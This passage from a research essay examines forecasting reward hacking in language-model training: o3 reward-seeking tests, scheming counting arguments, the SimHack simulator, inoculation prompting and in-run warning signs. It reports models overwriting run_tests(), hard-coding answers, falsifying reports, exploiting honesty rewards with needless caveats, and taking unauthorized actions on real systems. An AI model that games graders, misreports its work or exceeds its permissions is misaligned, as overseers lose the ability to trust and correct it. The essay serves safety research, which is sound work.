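| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The difference also grew in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The individual percentages are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty had this effect, whichever side the grader took.

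Someone reading only the models' written reasoning would have missed most of this. On the tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the early and late versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's measurements of Claude Fable 5's internal activity, which differed between training environments that were easy to hack and those that were not. This difference grew during training, and steering the activity away from the model's representation of the grader lowered the model's reward.

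Højmark and colleagues correctly predicted that reinforcement learning would increase reward-seeking. They had a strong hint, since earlier work had already found more reasoning about graders in later versions from the same run. They did not predict the size of the effect, or that it would be weaker on some tests. The results also do not test whether varied training favours reward-seeking, because the four versions differ in how long they had trained.

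All four versions also come from one run, so another run might have turned out differently. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course and doesn't cast much doubt on the o3 result, but it does count against Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently". A useful theory would have to predict the difference between o3 and Olmo from their starting models and training.

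### A trait that costs reward

In principle, training could also strengthen a trait that reward-seeking does not easily explain. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some of its tasks and does worse work on them without saying so. A model that cared only about its score would have no obvious reason to do this, but training might still strengthen the trait if it accompanied something that raised the score on other tasks.

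The Price equation would not be enough to forecast such a trait, because it holds for any trait that spreads, whatever the cause. Someone would first have to suspect the trait and then measure how it varied with reward in the training tasks.

### Do counting arguments predict scheming?

Before these measurements existed, researchers argued about which motives training would produce mainly from general principles. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* is about models that behave well in training to gain power later, which the report calls schemers. One of the arguments it examines runs roughly as follows:

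1. Training can produce a model that understands it is in training and has a goal reaching beyond the current task.
2. Such a model may see that scoring well protects its goal from modification, so it can score well whatever the goal is.
3. A model that isn't scheming scores well only if its goal is close to what the grader rewards.
4. There are therefore many more possible schemers with high scores than possible non-schemers.
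5. Other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a kind of model that has more versions.

Carlsmith gave more weight to a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming justify taking it seriously unless there is a reason to rule it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that are trained to pursue goals by standard methods and are capable enough to scheme.

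Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. There are 2^1000 ways to label a thousand new pictures "waterbird" or "landbird", and only one is correct. Counting would predict accuracy near 50%, yet trained networks often do much better. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with almost anything. On their view, a goal is a summary of how a model behaves, so the many possible schemers may not be real alternatives.

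The work on selection supports their objection to counting possible goals. Suppose that in Geodesic's toy model a wish to help starts at 4% of attempts, ten different scheming motives start at 1% each, and the other 86% of attempts fail. Scheming attempts initially outnumber helpful ones by 10 to 4. But by the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, the wish to help accounts for 78% of the successes, because it was the most common single motive. The result could reverse if all ten scheming motives involved the same reasoning about the grader, since rewarding one would then strengthen the others. The outcome depends on how often the model initially acts on each motive and how much the motives have in common, so the number of conceivable goals is a poor guide to it.

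The o3 experiments give some support to the claim that a model can understand its training and adjust its behaviour to score well. The late version of o3 adapted to what it believed about the grader, even when this meant breaking a promise. But Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal, so it provides no evidence that o3 had a goal beyond its current task.

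Reward-seeking also weakens the claim that non-schemers need a goal tailored to each task. A model whose one goal is a high score can do well in every environment, and Carlsmith treats such models as a separate category from schemers. Evidence that training favours reward-seeking is therefore not necessarily evidence that it favours scheming.

Another argument in Carlsmith's report relies on simplicity. Because almost any long-term goal would lead a schemer to score well, training could select one with an especially simple goal. Carlsmith thought this simplicity advantage was probably small. If a model already represents a million concepts, picking out any one of them as the goal takes only about 20 bits, and a schemer also needs extra reasoning to work out how to behave. For a strictly Bayesian learner, though, a 20-bit advantage between solutions that score equally well means odds of about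 a million to one. The advantage is negligible only if other influences, such as starting frequency and learning speed, matter more. None of the experiments on o3 measured the description length of a motive, so they don't test this argument.

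## Using forecasts to choose rewards and training recipes

A forecast can be useful without identifying the exact shortcut or motive a run will produce, as long as it leads to a better decision before the run starts. The developer could repair the reward, reorder the tasks, change the prompt, or cancel the run. Repairing the reward requires knowing which flaw the model will exploit, but choosing between two task orders only requires knowing which one will lead to hacking sooner.

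A natural way to prioritize repairs is by exposure (an exploit's base rate times the grader's acceptance rate), since Lyu and colleagues found that the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to it. If a developer finds two exploits, with exposures of 1.2% and 0.3%, and fixes the first, the second should take hold after about four times as many steps as the first would have. The repair delays hacking, but prevents it only if no remaining exploit can become common before the run ends.

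### Simulating a training run

SimHack, the simulator built by Deng and colleagues, forecasts when reward hacking will take hold under a given training recipe. A recipe consists of the starting model, the tasks and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems.

Most of the runs used 992 problems with the same loophole. The prompt included the name of the function that would check the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A model could therefore write its own run_tests(), and the grader would run it. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own. In a second environment, the grader also accepted programs that passed only the examples printed in the prompt, so a model could hard-code those answers.

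The researchers classified every attempt as correct, hacking or other. In the first environment, an attempt with a working program still counts as hacking if the model also wrote a harmful run_tests(), such as one that would pass a program that always returns 0.

SimHack contains no language model. It stores the probability of each category for each problem and updates these probabilities as training would. One simulated step works as follows:

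1. SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules for that step and draws a random category for each attempt from the problem's current probabilities. The standard recipe has 16 problems per step and 16 attempts at each.
2. It gives each attempt a reward and calculates its advantage over the other attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It combines the advantages of the correct and hacking attempts into a signal for the whole batch. Learned parameters set how much each problem and category contributes.
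4. It uses this signal to calculate two numbers for each problem and category, including problems outside the batch. The first, A, amplifies or shrinks the change that training has already made. The second, b, adds a new push.
5. It updates the log-odds of correct and hacking attempts relative to "other", then converts them back into probabilities.

Let Δ be the total change so far in the log-odds of hacking on one problem. The update is then

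new Δ = Δ + ρ × (A × Δ + b)

where ρ follows the recipe's learning rate. The full version also smooths each update by averaging it with earlier ones.

For example, suppose the starting model solves a problem correctly in 10% of attempts and hacks in 1%. If training has raised Δ to 2 for hacking and left the log-odds of correct attempts unchanged, the model now hacks in 6.9% of attempts. With A = 0.05, b = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the next step raises Δ to 2.2 and the hacking rate to 8.4%. The rate can rise even if the problem was not in the batch, because SimHack lets a hack rewarded on one problem encourage hacking on others. The simple growth equations for a single behaviour leave out this effect.

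The researchers fit the learned parameters to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe, by choosing the values that made the observed categories most likely at each step. To forecast a recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model, they kept those values, measured the larger model's starting probabilities by sampling from it, and simulated 100 runs. Their full dataset covers 325 real runs with 33 recipes. Those runs produced over 19.3 million attempts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

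### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used eight recipes for the larger model, with ten real runs of each. The recipes varied the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. SimHack's forecasts of the median onset had an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for forecasts from five real runs of the same recipe. Its rank correlation was also higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.67.

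The real runs did worse because the median of five runs varies a lot by chance, and comparing two sets of five includes the noise from both. SimHack's median is much steadier because it comes from 100 simulated runs. By a rough calculation, even someone who knew the median of all ten real runs would miss the median of a random five by about 12%, so SimHack did about as well as this test can measure.

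One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, made the test easier. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because hacking never took hold in either the real or the simulated runs. Deng and colleagues count such runs as reaching onset at the final step. Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

Because a cautious developer might care more about an unlucky run than a typical one, the researchers also predicted the step by which hacking would take hold in a fifth of runs. They penalized forecasts more for being too late than for being too early. SimHack's average penalty was 7.9%, barely better than the 8.3% for five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes.

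The base rate alone did not determine the onset, as one starting model hacked more often than another before training but reached the onset substantially later. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem also shifted the onset for the same starting model. More attempts could make the onset earlier, presumably because the model finds a rare hack sooner. If a hack appears in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing one, compared with 6.2% for a group of 64.

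The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Counting only these runs, SimHack saves compute once it replaces three large runs. The researchers don't report how much compute they used to measure the starting probabilities, but they sampled 1,024 attempts at each of the 992 problems. That is about a million attempts, roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model produces. Sampling takes less compute per attempt than training, and the same samples can be reused for every recipe with the same starting model, so the method makes most sense for comparing many recipes.

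### Choosing the order of tasks

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to compare task orders they had designed by hand to delay hacking. They picked four promising ones from the simulations alone, then trained real models on them. They compared the results with those from four ordinary orders: random, easiest problems first, most hackable problems first, and most hackable problems last. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders. Before onset, the share of correct programs written without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

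This is good evidence that task order can delay hacking, but weaker evidence that the simulator was needed. The researchers did not train on any of the designs that SimHack rated poorly, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from human design and how much from the simulator's choices. Still, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across all eight orders, which suggests that the simulator's ratings were informative.

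Starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives, although developers often use this order to speed up learning. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct attempts compete with the hacks. Prime Intellect similarly found that hacks spread fastest when the model could not improve at the task itself.

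SimHack can also identify the problems on which rewarding a hack most increases hacking on other problems. These can differ from the problems where hacking is most common. In the environment with visible examples, the highest-ranked problem was to count the ways of colouring a grid. The model's program returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. A developer with limited time could fix the graders for such problems first.

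The next two problems on the list are less convincing. In one, the program returned its input unchanged unless the input was 1, and in the other, it reversed some strings and joined them. Both could be poor guesses that happened to fit the examples. Deng and colleagues describe them as harmful shortcuts but do not report a run without the flagged problems, which would test whether those problems spread hacking.

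### Requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

Changing the prompt can be easier than repairing or reordering thousands of tasks. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removing it afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

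They argue that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. As in gradient starvation, whatever the model already predicts well has little effect on the weights. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the push towards that word (one minus the probability) falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more predictable, so the model still has to learn those.

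The content of the instruction matters. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three datasets, including one of insecure code. For the insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the code's flaws had no such effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a developer can tell in advance which instructions will work. They first measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. They then fine-tuned models with each instruction and measured how much of the behaviour remained without the instruction.

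| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation between eliciting the behaviour beforehand and preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Harassment | 0.69 |
| Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Python problems, Mixtral | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | 0.57 |
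| Python problems, Qwen 2 base | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | None, as no instruction elicited the behaviour |

The restaurant reviews are an ordinary shortcut problem. In training, every review tagged "ambiance" had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The conflict test reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance had higher ratings prevented most of the accuracy loss from the shortcut.

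A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between instructions. The comparison also included neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of the correlation may come from separating relevant instructions from irrelevant ones, which a person could do without a test. For agreement with wrong answers, the measure was better at ruling instructions out than at choosing the best one. Every instruction that failed to elicit the behaviour also failed to prevent it, but three that elicited it strongly did little to prevent it either. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

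The Qwen 2 result shows that the measure can also miss instructions that work. Several instructions reduced hard-coding in that model even though none had elicited it beforehand, perhaps because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions also often failed to elicit harmful advice, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The paper also includes traits chosen because a prompt can't easily elicit them.

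Both 2025 papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to hack also raises the base rate of hacking, so hacking should start sooner. The hope is that the model will then hack only when told to. Africa and Holmes (2026) say in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They also note that Anthropic used it in high-risk settings when training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

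Inoculation can leave behind a phrase that brings the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on dangerous sports advice, using a form of inoculation that also included safe examples. When a user typed the training instruction, 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then replaced the instruction with a new token that users can't type, which reduced the figure to 0.1%. But the new method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

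The test that Wichers and colleagues propose takes little compute because it only requires sampling from the original model. But it predicts only how well a remedy will work, and a developer must already know which behaviour to prevent.

### Warnings that come during a run

Some signs of hacking appear only after training has begun. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a grader that had three known loopholes. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it got past the tests. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Their warning score is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

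This score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Hacking stayed above 25% of attempts from about step 164, so the warning came about 40 steps earlier. The score also gave information that the current hacking rate did not. Among versions of the model that hacked in under 5% of attempts, the average hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low warning scores and 37% for those with high ones.

Beigi and colleagues did not fix the 0.35 threshold in advance, but they report the same order of events with nearby values. A greater limitation for planning is that by step 124, a developer has already done three-quarters of the training up to the point where hacking takes hold. EleutherAI's estimates of rare exploits also need early versions of the model from the same run, and its researchers warn that a model may find an exploit that nobody is monitoring.

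Repairing the reward in the middle of a run may also be too late to remove an exploit the model has already learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the full tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its warning score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed grader, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

A developer can avoid this by going back to a version of the model from before the problem began. Anthropic did so in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding needless caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and continued from an earlier version, discarding three days of training that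 a good forecast could have saved.

### What laboratories do before a run

Anthropic also reviews its training environments automatically before and during runs. By spring 2026, it was creating environments faster than it could check them, and loopholes and configuration errors were appearing faster than it could fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and did not reinstate them until someone had fixed them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

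This is screening rather than forecasting. A reviewer can find a flaw in a grader without knowing whether the model will exploit it, how soon, or whether the behavior will spread to other tasks. Reflection AI's predictions of reward gains are closer to a quantitative forecast, but they don't show whether the model will gain reward by doing the task as intended or by exploiting the grader.

Laboratories have also failed to anticipate some problems even in finished models. After Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The company's existing evaluations had not detected them, and the company paused internal access to the model. Forecasting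 such failures before training is even harder because there is no finished model to test.

### The case against relying on forecasts

SimHack got its good results under conditions that a frontier developer rarely has. The researchers knew the loophole and could reliably detect its use. All the recipes used the same pool of problems, which SimHack requires because it learns separate parameters for each problem. The researchers also kept the reward formula the same. Their experiments therefore support using forecasts to choose a task order or learning rate, but they did not test whether SimHack could compare two rewards.

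The largest model had 4 billion parameters and came from the same family as the smaller one. Forecasts may not carry over between families. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, taught four models about three loopholes through invented documents, then trained them in the same coding environment. Over two runs each, both Olmo models learned to hack every time, and the two GPT-OSS models never did. The Olmo models had started from earlier stages of training, so the difference may not be due to the family alone. Whatever the cause, a simulator fitted to the Olmo runs would have to predict from the GPT-OSS models' initial behaviour that they would not learn to hack.

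A more capable model may also find exploits that a smaller one never tries. If nobody has seen an exploit, SimHack has no category for it, and the detector may mislabel it. An incorrect program that passed the full test suite, for example, would count as correct. A forecast of late onset could then do harm if it led a developer to spend less effort checking the environments.

Delaying hacking also has limited value in a long training run. The best task orders roughly doubled the time before hacking took hold, which helps a developer who can stop training early. SimHack's larger runs typically involved about 50,000 attempts, while Reflection AI's training involved over 100 million. If a frontier run has to continue long past the predicted onset, doubling the time before hacking may not change the final model much.

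### The case for using them anyway

Ranking recipes requires less accuracy than predicting the exact outcome. Suppose a model needs 150 steps to learn a task, and hacking is predicted to begin at step 80, 110 or 200, depending on the recipe. Even if each forecast could be up to 20% too early or too late, only the third recipe leaves enough time. If the first two were the only options, the developer would have good reason not to start training. The forecasts must cover the exploits that emerge first, but they don't have to describe what the hacks will look like.

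Anthropic's account suggests that developers can't fix every loophole before training, so they have to decide what to repair first and which recipe is safest with some loopholes still open. Forecasting which loopholes matter would help with both decisions. Even a moderately accurate forecast could put the most dangerous environments at the top of the repair list, and a wrong one would do little harm if the developer kept reviewing the other environments and monitoring the run.

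Frontier laboratories are well placed to test this because they already have records of environments and past runs. To study the effects of reward hacking, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that a model had hacked in an earlier run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. The trained model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to take harmful actions to do so. A laboratory could use the same records to count how many flagged environments a model later hacked, and how many hacked environments the reviewers had missed. To test predictions of timing as well, it could record before the next run when it expects hacking to begin in each environment.
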